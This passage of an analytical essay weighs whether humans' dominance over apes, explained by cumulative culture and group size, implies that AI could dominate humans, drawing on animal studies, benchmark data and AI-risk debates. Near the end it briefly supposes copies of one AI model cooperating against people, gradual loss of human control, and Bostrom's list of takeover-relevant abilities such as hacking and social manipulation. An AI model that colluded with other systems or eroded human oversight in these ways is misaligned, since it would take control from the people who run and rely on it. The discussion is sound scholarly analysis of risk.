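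Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best person in the group. If everyone copied only their parents, or only the majority, the link between group size and skill would disappear. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people start with their parents and then switch if they see someone better. Henrich had already allowed for this in his paper. If a proportion p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, the change in skill is p times as large, and the threshold stays at 616 learners. But this assumes that children who copy their parents become as skilled as them on average. If they end up less skilled, a group needs more than 616 learners to keep improving.

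The results from real societies are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex technology. Two supported a link with population size and six did not, and several found that tools were more complex where the food supply was riskier. Henrich and colleagues answer that some of these studies counted only the people in each society, when they should have counted everyone who shared ideas, including neighbours. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain almost any negative result by saying that ideas travelled further than the researchers thought.

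The link looks stronger among farmers and herders. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 such groups in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Larger societies also tend to have specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get better because they practise more. Laboratory experiments cited by Henrich and colleagues support the effect of group size, so it is probably real in some conditions. However, the Tasmanian evidence is too uncertain to prove that group size caused the losses there.

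### Whether other animals have cumulative culture

Some researchers think apes learn from one another only what they could have invented themselves. According to this "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, a chimpanzee that sees another use a stick may start using one sooner, but it could have found the technique alone. Two experiments published in 2024 tested the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented themselves.

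In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees, in two groups, three months to work out how to get food from a puzzle box. Opening the box took three steps, according to Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other*. No chimpanzee succeeded. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group to open it, and 14 others learned how over the next three months.

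*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. The bees had to open a box in two steps, and only the second earned food. Untrained bees failed to open it even after up to 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step as well. About a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps, although they never got a reward for the first.

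These results are good evidence that animals can learn skills they had failed to invent. However, people designed the solutions and trained the first animals. Neither experiment showed animals adding a step of their own, which they would have to do for knowledge to keep growing. Chimpanzees' learning also has limits. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that chimpanzees failed to learn a skill that human ancestors mastered millions of years ago.

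There is indirect evidence of accumulation in the wild. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram et al., 2024) compared foraging techniques with genetic traces of migration between chimpanzee populations. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share techniques that use a set of tools, such as a strong stick to open a termite nest and a thin one to fish out the termites. Female chimpanzees usually move to a new group when they grow up and could take techniques with them. This fits Henrich's idea that contact gives learners more individuals to choose from. But nobody watched the toolsets develop, so they might have appeared in one step or several.

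Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animals have cumulative culture but think human culture is special because it has no fixed limit. Humpback whale songs, for example, become more complex as they spread, but they remain songs. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* illustrates the difference with an imaginary group of chimpanzees that gradually learn to choose better stones for cracking nuts, until they reach the limit of what a fist and a stone can do. People got past that limit by tying the stone to a stick. The same idea also helps with cutting and throwing, so one discovery led to many others.

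In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that animals may have trouble imagining long sequences of actions or goals within goals. His example is making his sons' breakfast, which involves collecting the equipment, cooking and serving, each with its own steps. This is a plausible explanation of why human culture is open-ended, but it is still a hypothesis. Unlike a theory based only on copying, it gives an important role to what each mind can do.

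### Culture or individual reasoning

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural niche* (2011), credit humans' success mainly to cumulative culture. They agree that people are more intelligent than other animals, but think no individual is intelligent enough to work out how to live in the Arctic. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a sympathetic review of Henrich's book, say the book similarly attributes humans' dominance over most of the creatures around them to what people have built up together, not to the "smartness" of individuals.

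The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives more credit to individual reasoning. He argues that people live by working out causes and effects. They design traps, make poisons and cook plants that would otherwise be inedible, and they develop these methods much faster than other species can evolve new defences. Language and cooperation also matter in his account, because they let people trade what they have worked out.

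The two sides therefore disagree more about how useful techniques arise than about whether people reason and share knowledge. Nardoo fits the view of Boyd and his colleagues well, because the harm from preparing it badly appears slowly and is hard to trace to a missing step. Careful copying protects people even if they don't know what the step does. The hammer fits Pinker's view better, because someone has to understand why a handle helps, and not just copy hammers, to put one on an axe.

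If Pinker is right, premise 3, that humans dominate apes because they rank above them, needs little change. On his view, better reasoning gave humans their power, and they became dominant late only because inventions took a long time to add up. If Boyd, Richerson and Henrich are right, premise 3 leaves out most of the explanation. Humans needed to be good at learning from one another, but they also needed many people to learn from and thousands of generations to do it. An animal that reasoned better than a human but had nobody to learn from might have had very little power.

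Culture can let one human group dominate another without any difference in inborn intelligence. British colonists took control of Tasmania within a few decades of settling there in 1803. Henrich's model assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so on his account the colonists' advantage came from knowledge and numbers. Intelligence may still help explain why humans dominate apes, since both the colonists and the Aboriginal Tasmanians could learn from others far better than any ape can.

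It may be impossible to say how much of humans' power over apes comes from individual ability and how much from culture. In Henrich's model, α depends on the learners' minds as well as on the difficulty of the skill. If a typical ape lost 10 points in learning a skill and a typical person lost 7, with β still at 1, apes would need about 12,400 learners to improve, 20 times as many as people would. In that case 800 people would make progress, but 800 apes would not, and neither would 100 people. Since progress stops if either ability or numbers are too low, there is no natural way to say how much each contributes.

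Culture and brains also affected each other's evolution. According to a contributor's summary of Henrich's theory in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, food processing let people manage with smaller stomachs and larger brains, and larger brains let them learn and invent more. People who were better at learning how to prepare food would then have had an advantage, so natural selection would have favoured brains suited to culture. If this is right, part of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains is a result of culture, even when a psychologist measures it as a difference in individual ability.

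## How many abilities dominance requires

Humans are weaker than chimpanzees and slower than cheetahs, yet they largely decide what happens to both. One group can therefore dominate another without being better at everything, at least if physical abilities count. How many abilities it must be better in depends on what each contributes to dominance.

### Four roles an ability can play

In a contest between two groups, an ability can play any of four roles:

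- It decides the contest, so the group with more of it tends to win.
- It produces substitutes for other abilities, as toolmaking does for strength.
- It is needed only up to a minimum, and having more makes little difference.
- It is irrelevant.

Humans had to be better than apes at whatever made humans dominant. The ability to build up knowledge as a group is a likely candidate because it fits how late humans became dominant.

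Humans also had to be better than chimpanzees at producing substitutes for strength. If chimpanzees could make spears as good as people's, they would have the spears as well as stronger muscles, and toolmaking would give people no advantage over them. Chimpanzees use tools and hunt in groups, but neither makes up for much missing strength. *Prey preferences of the chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)* reports that chimpanzees prefer prey of 7.6 kg or less and avoid adult baboons, which are too large to catch safely. Human hunter-gatherers take animals weighing up to 2.76 times as much as an adult woman. Comparing the prey chimpanzees prefer with the largest prey humans take overstates the difference, but the difference is still large.

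Numbers can also substitute for strength. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon in 2019. Each time, a party of 27 chimpanzees came across a small group of gorillas and killed an infant. In the first attack, about nine males surrounded the silverback, an adult male gorilla much heavier than any of them, and hit him until he retreated. But killing two infants falls far short of controlling gorillas, and the same chimpanzees had met gorillas peacefully nine times in earlier years.

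Humans needed some abilities only up to a minimum. Why Evolution Is True's *Did humans evolve to fill a "cognitive niche"?* (2010) lists three things that, according to Pinker, prepared human ancestors to live by reasoning: hands that can grip, a varied diet that included meat, and life in groups. Chimpanzees have all three to some degree, so these features can't be sufficient. Strength is also needed only up to a minimum. A person must be strong enough to draw a bow or swing an axe, but a chimpanzee's extra strength would add little to the power of someone with a gun.

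A bat's echolocation doesn't affect whether people control the cave where it roosts. The chimpanzee Ayumu's memory for numerals seems equally unimportant, since a person could photograph the numerals instead of memorizing them. AGI Friday's newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in very specific ways, but argues that at some point this stops mattering because chimpanzees survive only if humans let them. That seems right about chimpanzees today, but it doesn't identify which human abilities made the chimpanzees' advantages unimportant.

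How much an ability matters can depend on the situation. Strength probably decides the outcome if someone is locked in a room with an angry chimpanzee, but the chimpanzee's strength is irrelevant if a logging company wants its forest.

### A formula for substitutes and bottlenecks

Economists have a standard formula for how inputs such as labour and machinery combine to produce goods. It can also illustrate how abilities might combine to produce power:

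power = (Σ w × x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the level of an ability and w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one ability can replace another. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the power of humans and apes this way.

Suppose a human scores 1 for strength and 10 for toolmaking, an ape scores 2 for each, and the two abilities have equal weight. If ρ is 1, the abilities are perfect substitutes and power is their average, like a composite score. The human gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, and the ape gets 2. If ρ is −1, a high score in one ability compensates less for a low score in the other. The human now gets 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.82, which is less than the ape's unchanged score of 2.

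| ρ | Human (1, 10) | Ape (2, 2) | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 | Human |
| Close to 0 | 3.16 | 2 | Human |
| −1 | 1.82 | 2 | Ape |
| Far below −1 | Close to 1 | 2 | Ape |

With these scores, the human wins as long as ρ is above about −0.78. When ρ is −1, the human loses however good its toolmaking, because even unlimited toolmaking would raise its power only to 2. But raising its strength from 1 to 1.2 gives it a power of 2.14, which is enough to win even though it is still much weaker than the ape. So an ability can matter a great deal below some minimum even if the winner doesn't need to be better at it.

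Two abilities are substitutes if one can achieve the same result as the other, and bottlenecks if it can't. A hunter who is too weak to hold an animal down can kill it from a distance with a spear, so toolmaking can replace strength. But planning can't make up for a dolphin's lack of hands. Substitution also depends on how much time there is. Someone surprised by a leopard at night can't start making a spear, whereas a village that loses people to leopards has months to make spears and organise a hunt. An invention can therefore let people work around a bottleneck. A single value of ρ for all abilities is a simplification, because some abilities are easier to replace than others.

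The formula also shows why counting abilities is a poor way to predict who wins. Suppose one mind scores 1 on each of ten equally weighted abilities, while another scores 10 on nine of them and 0.1 on the last. If ρ is −1, the second mind loses, with a power of 0.92 against 1, even though it is ahead on nine abilities. If ρ is 1, a mind that scores 20 on one ability and 0.5 on the other nine beats the first mind by 2.45 to 1, even though it is ahead on only one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the sibling who is better at two thousand things is surely more capable overall, but could still lose a contest that depended on the one remaining skill.

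### Chimpanzees and leopards

If greater intelligence generally brings dominance, smarter animals should dominate less smart ones. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that they don't seem to. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't control leopards' lives the way humans do, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post is by a self-described non-expert who knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or run the local ecosystem. It concludes that something other than a higher rank in intelligence separates humans from other animals.

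Leopards are dangerous to chimpanzees, but it is hard to say how dangerous. Zuberbühler and Jenny (2002), in *Leopard predation and primate evolution*, examined 200 leopard droppings from the Taï forest and found chimpanzee remains in only one. They also tracked a female leopard that never approached a party of chimpanzees. She moved away or changed direction on 6 of the 15 occasions when chimpanzees were calling or drumming nearby. They suggest that chimpanzees may have become too large to be a leopard's main prey.

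On the other hand, *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter* (Corredor-Ospina, Kreyer and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by Boesch that leopards caused almost 40% of adult deaths in some chimpanzee populations. Both findings could be true, because leopards might rarely eat chimpanzees and still be a major danger to a small population that breeds slowly. By Zuberbühler and Jenny's figures, chimpanzees made up less than 1% of the monkeys and apes in the forest, so one chimpanzee among the 64 primates in the droppings is at least as many as one would expect from their numbers.

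Chimpanzees also sometimes chase leopards and even take their prey. In July 2020, Corredor-Ospina and colleagues watched bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo surround a young male leopard in a tree. Eleven mature bonobos screamed and shook branches, and three repeatedly came within about five metres of it. The leopard chased them off several times, but neither side touched the other, and after about two hours the bonobos left to feed.

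To dominate leopards, chimpanzees would have to be able to decide the fate of leopards as a group, for example by driving them out of a forest for good. Leopards killing chimpanzees does not rule this out, since leopards occasionally kill people too. But there is no sign that chimpanzees have this ability, so the post's argument still stands. The argument assumes that chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards, which is likely, though most of the evidence for a general factor of intelligence across species comes from primates.

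One commenter on the post uses the game of Chicken to question whether the smarter side should be expected to win at all. Two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses, but both die if neither does. A driver who visibly can't swerve will beat a rational opponent, whose best remaining choice is to get out of the way. A less intelligent player can therefore win by having fewer options. This may help explain standoffs like the one in the tree, where either side could have injured the other. It explains much less about humans and apes, because orangutans can't threaten a palm-oil company with comparable harm.

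### Whether a threshold explains both cases

A defender of premise 3 can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, where it produces weapons, organisation and accumulated knowledge that give an overwhelming advantage. On this view, chimpanzees and leopards are both below the threshold, so chimpanzees' greater intelligence can't make up for leopards' teeth and claws. Humans are above it, so the same theory explains why humans rule both species.

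Henrich's model shows how such a threshold could arise. A modest difference in how well individuals copy skills could separate a species that keeps accumulating knowledge from one that never starts.

The fossil record gives the idea some support. *Meta-learning provides a robust framework to discern taxonomic carnivore agency* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Cifuentes-Alcobendas and colleagues, 2025) describes computer models trained on 1,296 tooth marks made by lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles. The models classified two marks on the jaw of a *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, as a leopard's with a probability of at least 88%. The classification of a mark on a second individual was much less certain. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* (Daujeard, Geraads and colleagues, 2016) reports carnivore tooth marks on a human thigh bone from Morocco that is about 500,000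 years old. By then hominins had larger brains than chimpanzees, but big animals were still eating them. However, a tooth mark does not prove that the animal made the kill, and a few deaths are weak evidence about which species had more power.

Another study, *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020), found no sign of a threshold. It analysed fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Species heavier than about 21 kg died out faster as hominin brains grew, while the extinction rate of smaller ones stayed constant. A model in which extinctions rose steadily with brain size fitted better than models in which brain size had no effect until a certain date. Faurby and colleagues suggest that hominins may have taken carnivores' food, perhaps by driving them off carcasses with thorny branches,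 in which case a simple tool was already making up for a lack of strength.

This would mean that power over other animals grew gradually, but the evidence is uncertain. Forests shrank as hominin brains grew, and forest cover also explained the extinctions well. Faurby and colleagues favour hominins as the cause because, judging by where carnivores live in Africa today, the changes in climate and vegetation should have had little effect on the proportion of large carnivores. Even if they are right, brain size may be a proxy for better tools or larger groups, which are harder to measure from fossils. A species can also starve its rivals without having control over them.

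The threshold reply is plausible, but it changes premise 3 from the claim that a higher-ranking mind tends to dominate a lower-ranking one to the claim that minds above a threshold dominate minds below it. The new premise is close to the post's conclusion, and it makes no prediction about two groups that are both above the threshold. Neanderthals might have been above it, but they are extinct, so nobody can test their intelligence.

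It is also unclear which development marks the threshold. Readers of the post propose weapons better than any animal's natural ones, shelter and stored food, cooperation in very large groups, and knowledge passed down over generations. These proposals would make different abilities decisive and put the change at very different times. Stone-tipped spears, for example, are hundreds of thousands of years older than farming, which lets people store large amounts of food.

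### Why one case cannot identify the abilities

Which abilities a group has matters more than how many, but human history can't show exactly which ones were necessary. Humans differ from other animals in many ways at once, and nobody can rerun history without one of those differences.

Skilled hands, large brains, language and cooperation in large groups are four of the differences that might explain human dominance. There are 15 ways to combine one or more of them, and the fact that humans are dominant doesn't show which combinations would be enough. Monkeys have fairly skilled hands, elephants have larger brains than people, and ants cooperate in huge colonies, but none of them dominates other animals as humans do. If none of these three features is enough by itself, 12 combinations remain. No other animal has a full human language, so comparisons with living species can't show what language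 would do alone or with only one of the other three.

Some of the differences may also be results of human success rather than its original causes. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that as human ancestors came to depend on shared knowledge for finding food, natural selection favoured shared intentionality and other abilities that helped them pass it on. These abilities could still have helped humans dominate apes much later, but they would not explain how human ancestors first took a different path. A second species that gained similar power without language, or without hands, would help to separate the possible causes, but no such species exists on Earth.

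## What uneven abilities mean for the comparison with AI

AI systems could gain power over other minds, as humans did. But they differ from humans in ways that matter to the comparison. They have language but no hands, and anyone with enough computers can copy them.

The argument from apes to AI is weaker than it first looked. Premise 1 requires a scale that ranks all minds, and nobody has found one. Humans outrank apes on most abilities, as premise 2 suggests, but perhaps not on all. Premise 3 leaves out the knowledge and large populations that helped humans turn their abilities into dominance. Even so, an AI could dominate humans without ranking above them on a universal scale, though it would need whatever gave humans their power or something that works as well.

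### AI's ability profile in late 2026

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. It scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code changes on whether the software's maintainers would accept them. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, 41.3% of its work was at least as good as a professional's.

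Comparing the model with people shows its unevenness better than comparing these percentages with each other, because one test may simply be harder than another. The exam covers so many fields that probably no single person could match 74.2%. A chemist, for example, would struggle with most of the questions on ancient languages. On the Remote Labor Index, professionals set the standard, and Fable 5.2 fell short of it on almost 59% of projects. So the model probably knows more than any one person, but often does worse than an ordinary professional at that professional's own job. Kelly would expect a profile like this, and so would Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

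The gaps are closing quickly. The best scores were 8% on the exam in early 2025 and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index that October. Specific examples of AI failure go out of date even faster. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, argues that humans and AI don't belong on one scale because no human could grow up with AI's mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Its example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could program and speak dozens of languages but wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The day after the post appeared, OpenAI released a new model, and a reader reported that it wrote exactly 269 words.

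Another reader asked when AI would far surpass human experts even at its weaker tasks. A defender of the post replied that, on current trends, AI would soon be superhuman at advanced mathematics but only moderately good at ordering pizza. A later commenter predicted that AI would go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, which would make the line a reasonable summary. AI has since improved at both academic questions and practical work, but its lead over people is still much larger on academic questions.

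### Whether any mind is general

Some researchers deny that even people have general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that there is no such thing and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people seem general to themselves because they only consider problems they can imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but Hassabis thinks that a brain with enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything a computer can compute.

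LeCun answered by calculating that brains can carry out only a vanishingly small share of the possible ways to sort visual inputs into two groups. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one yes-or-no signal, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. A few quadrillion bits would be enough to describe all of a brain's connections, which is far too few to specify most of those ways. He also thought he and Hassabis disagreed largely about words.

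LeCun is right that no mind is good at everything, which agrees with Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent beats another in every computable environment. But nearly all of his sorting tasks are random and never come up in life. If humans and AI systems compete, it will be at things like earning money, designing machines and persuading people. Even if both are specialised, the AI could still be better at most of the tasks that matter.

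### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

AI models are easier to compare with one another than with people. Epoch AI, a research group, combines their scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is:

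score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score 27%. One can infer from those two scores that the models are 3 units apart. Epoch AI works backwards in this way from a large collection of results to find the values of C, D and α that fit best. Two models can get comparable ratings without taking the same tests if other models have taken tests from both sets. In November 2026 the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record rating of 174 for Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

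A single rating is a good summary only if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports that one dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks, and it names the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

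### A general factor in AI

Other researchers have applied factor analysis to AI models, as psychologists do to people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40% to 60% as the typical range for humans.

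The samples differ in ways that probably inflate the AI figures. Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A sample of toddlers and adults would produce a very strong general factor for the same reason. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies tune them to do well on well-known benchmarks.

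Krakauer reduced the first problem by comparing models within shorter periods. The table gives the results for four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
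| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to models trained to reason at length before answering, which he suggests made AI abilities more specialised. He acknowledges that the samples are too small to confirm this. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance, and its share is usually well above that by chance. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some tests, which leaves few differences for a factor to explain.

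None of these results shows where people belong on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that one axis fits AI models because they are similar to each other, and that another fits people for the same reason. If people took AI benchmarks or AI models took IQ tests, each axis would still measure something, but much less. Lewis imagines how a bat scientist might describe humans: "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". Like the invented minds A and B, a person and an AI model can each be ahead on some abilities, in which case their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets.

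### Why distances between models are uncertain

Lewis mainly argues that even among AI models, nobody can measure how much better one is than another. That would take an interval scale. The intervals on the ECI, which looks like such a scale, depend on the curve that converts scores into capability. Other curves would fit the data about as well and space the models somewhat differently.

The benchmarks also change, because researchers design new tests to distinguish between current models. ECI ratings began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Researchers were also introducing many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, which suited those models. Lewis therefore suspects that part of the acceleration came from the new tests, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

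METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to these times, the 426-minute gain between the two versions would be bigger than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis finds this implausible. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady progress in ability would look exponential when measured in minutes.

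This makes it hard to give a clear meaning to the claim that AI could be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. It is a weaker objection to premise 4, that an AI could rank above humans, because that premise requires only an order. Lewis agrees that benchmark scores usually put models in roughly the right order.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding tries to measure such distances in chess. He puts an early beginner's rating at about 300 and the highest human rating ever at 2882, and estimates that a perfect machine would be rated about 3600. By these figures, the range of human players is far wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play, the reverse of the spacing in Yudkowsky's diagram. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

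Chess ratings measure the chance of winning, though, and the best engines draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. An engine could therefore play better without gaining many points. Perfect play is also an upper limit in chess, and nobody knows whether science or politics has a limit close to what people can already do.

### Intelligence, tools and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparisons of species should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and say people get it from technology. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but technology lets them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such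 tool, so they think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that people are already close to the limit.

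The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980 someone might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found amateurs who did better, and teams of those amateurs did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never thought of human ability as fixed by biology, and that better data and tools, which people can use too, move the limit.

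The AI Futures Project also defends the word "intelligent" by citing a 2017 parody, a mock proof that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A long, thin snake is hard to compare with a person, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a good reply to anyone who calls such comparisons meaningless, because the jet is larger in height, weight and volume. But it doesn't support premise 3, because blue whales are also larger than people in all those ways, and people still hunted them almost to extinction.

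Narayanan and Kapoor are right that technology is part of human power, and the fact that humans became dominant so late supports them. But a spear adds to its owner's power because the owner controls where it goes, and AI adds to people's power only if they control it too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. If the same became true of running companies and armies, people with AI would be powerful only for as long as the AI did what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can reach, and their case depends on whether those methods work. Because apes didn't build humans, comparing the two is little help in judging that.

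In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that a person's power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. If intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if power came from skill with abstract ideas, physicists would be running the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain to build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

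This is a good reason to doubt stories about a lone genius machine, but much of the conclusion still holds. Chimpanzees lost their forests to large numbers of people who could work together, not to a genius. Automated firms could similarly take over much of the economy without any one of them being brilliant. A reader of Patel's essay adds that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI might cooperate more closely than people can.

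### Steps that happen only once

Vinding objects to the comparison itself, arguing that two differences between humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one that nobody can take again. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from no technology that builds on earlier technology to a great deal of it. A future AI could improve on today's physics, but that would be a smaller change than going from no physics to what people know now.

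He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. People can, and their sciences of computation, evolution and economics already apply to minds more capable than their own. This is a persuasive argument that people could understand such machines in general terms, but they may still miss the details, just as a novice can know the rules of chess perfectly and not see why a grandmaster's move wins.

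One group can dominate another, however, without having an ability that the other lacks entirely. The British colonists and the Aboriginal Tasmanians both had language and accumulated technology, and a difference in degree was enough for the colonists to take control. It is also hard to rule out abilities that humans lack entirely, since an ape that lived before language evolved could not have known that it lacked language.

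Vinding disputes the expectation that one machine will suddenly far surpass everyone else, as if a better brain were all that separated humans from chimpanzees. The evidence that human power grew with accumulated knowledge supports him. He says that he is not arguing for complacency about AI.

### Whether AI systems share the sources of human power

If culture made humans powerful, an AI as intelligent as one person might not be powerful at all. Katja Grace makes this argument in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not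 expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

Grace adds that intelligence often brings little power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's information and at coordinating with one another. If she is right, explaining human power by culture could make AI look more dangerous than explaining it by individual intelligence.

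Language models start with much of human culture, but not all of it, because they learn from text that people wrote. Grace notes that people also learn from habits, from one another and from using things that others made. The recipe for preparing nardoo safely would have been useless to Burke and Wills if nobody had written it down.

AI systems can also pass on what they know without the copying losses (α) that make group size so important in Henrich's model. A single copy of an AI model's files preserves everything the model has learned, and when a company trains a model to do something new, every later copy can do it too. But other copies usually don't learn what one copy works out during a single task unless it shares its notes or the company uses them in training.

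Exact copying also has a disadvantage, because progress in Henrich's model depends on variation between learners (β), and exact copies may vary little. If ten people each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one solves it is about 40%. If ten copies of a model each have the same 5% chance but always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 5%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers are partly random and they can start from different instructions. AI systems may therefore preserve knowledge much more easily than people do, but an extra copy may add less to the search for new ideas than an extra person would.

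Grace's other doubts are about AI systems' place in society. Bob's power comes partly from his job, money and legal rights. People could refuse to give these to AI systems, and the systems' earnings would normally go to their owners. A system that produced a valuable invention might therefore be no more powerful than before.

One answer is that these limits apply to systems only slightly better than people, and companies will keep building more capable ones until some system no longer needs permission. But people's defences should improve too, partly with the help of other AI systems. A modern soldier could defeat many more unarmed civilians than an ancient one could, but can't seize a country alone because other soldiers are armed too. Much then depends on whether AI systems would cooperate against people. Copies of the same model might do so more easily than human conspirators. Another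 answer is that people could lose control gradually. They might keep legal ownership of the economy while AI systems made more and more of the decisions, until the owners could no longer tell whether they were getting what they wanted.

### Which abilities would be enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could give an AI great strategic power: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He thought a system that could improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. The list fits the evidence from apes better than a single scale does, because it names abilities that could decide a contest or make up for missing ones. Humanity's Last Exam tests none of the six directly. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing economic productivity,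 so the 41.3% result on it may matter more to the question of dominance than the 74.2% result on Humanity's Last Exam.

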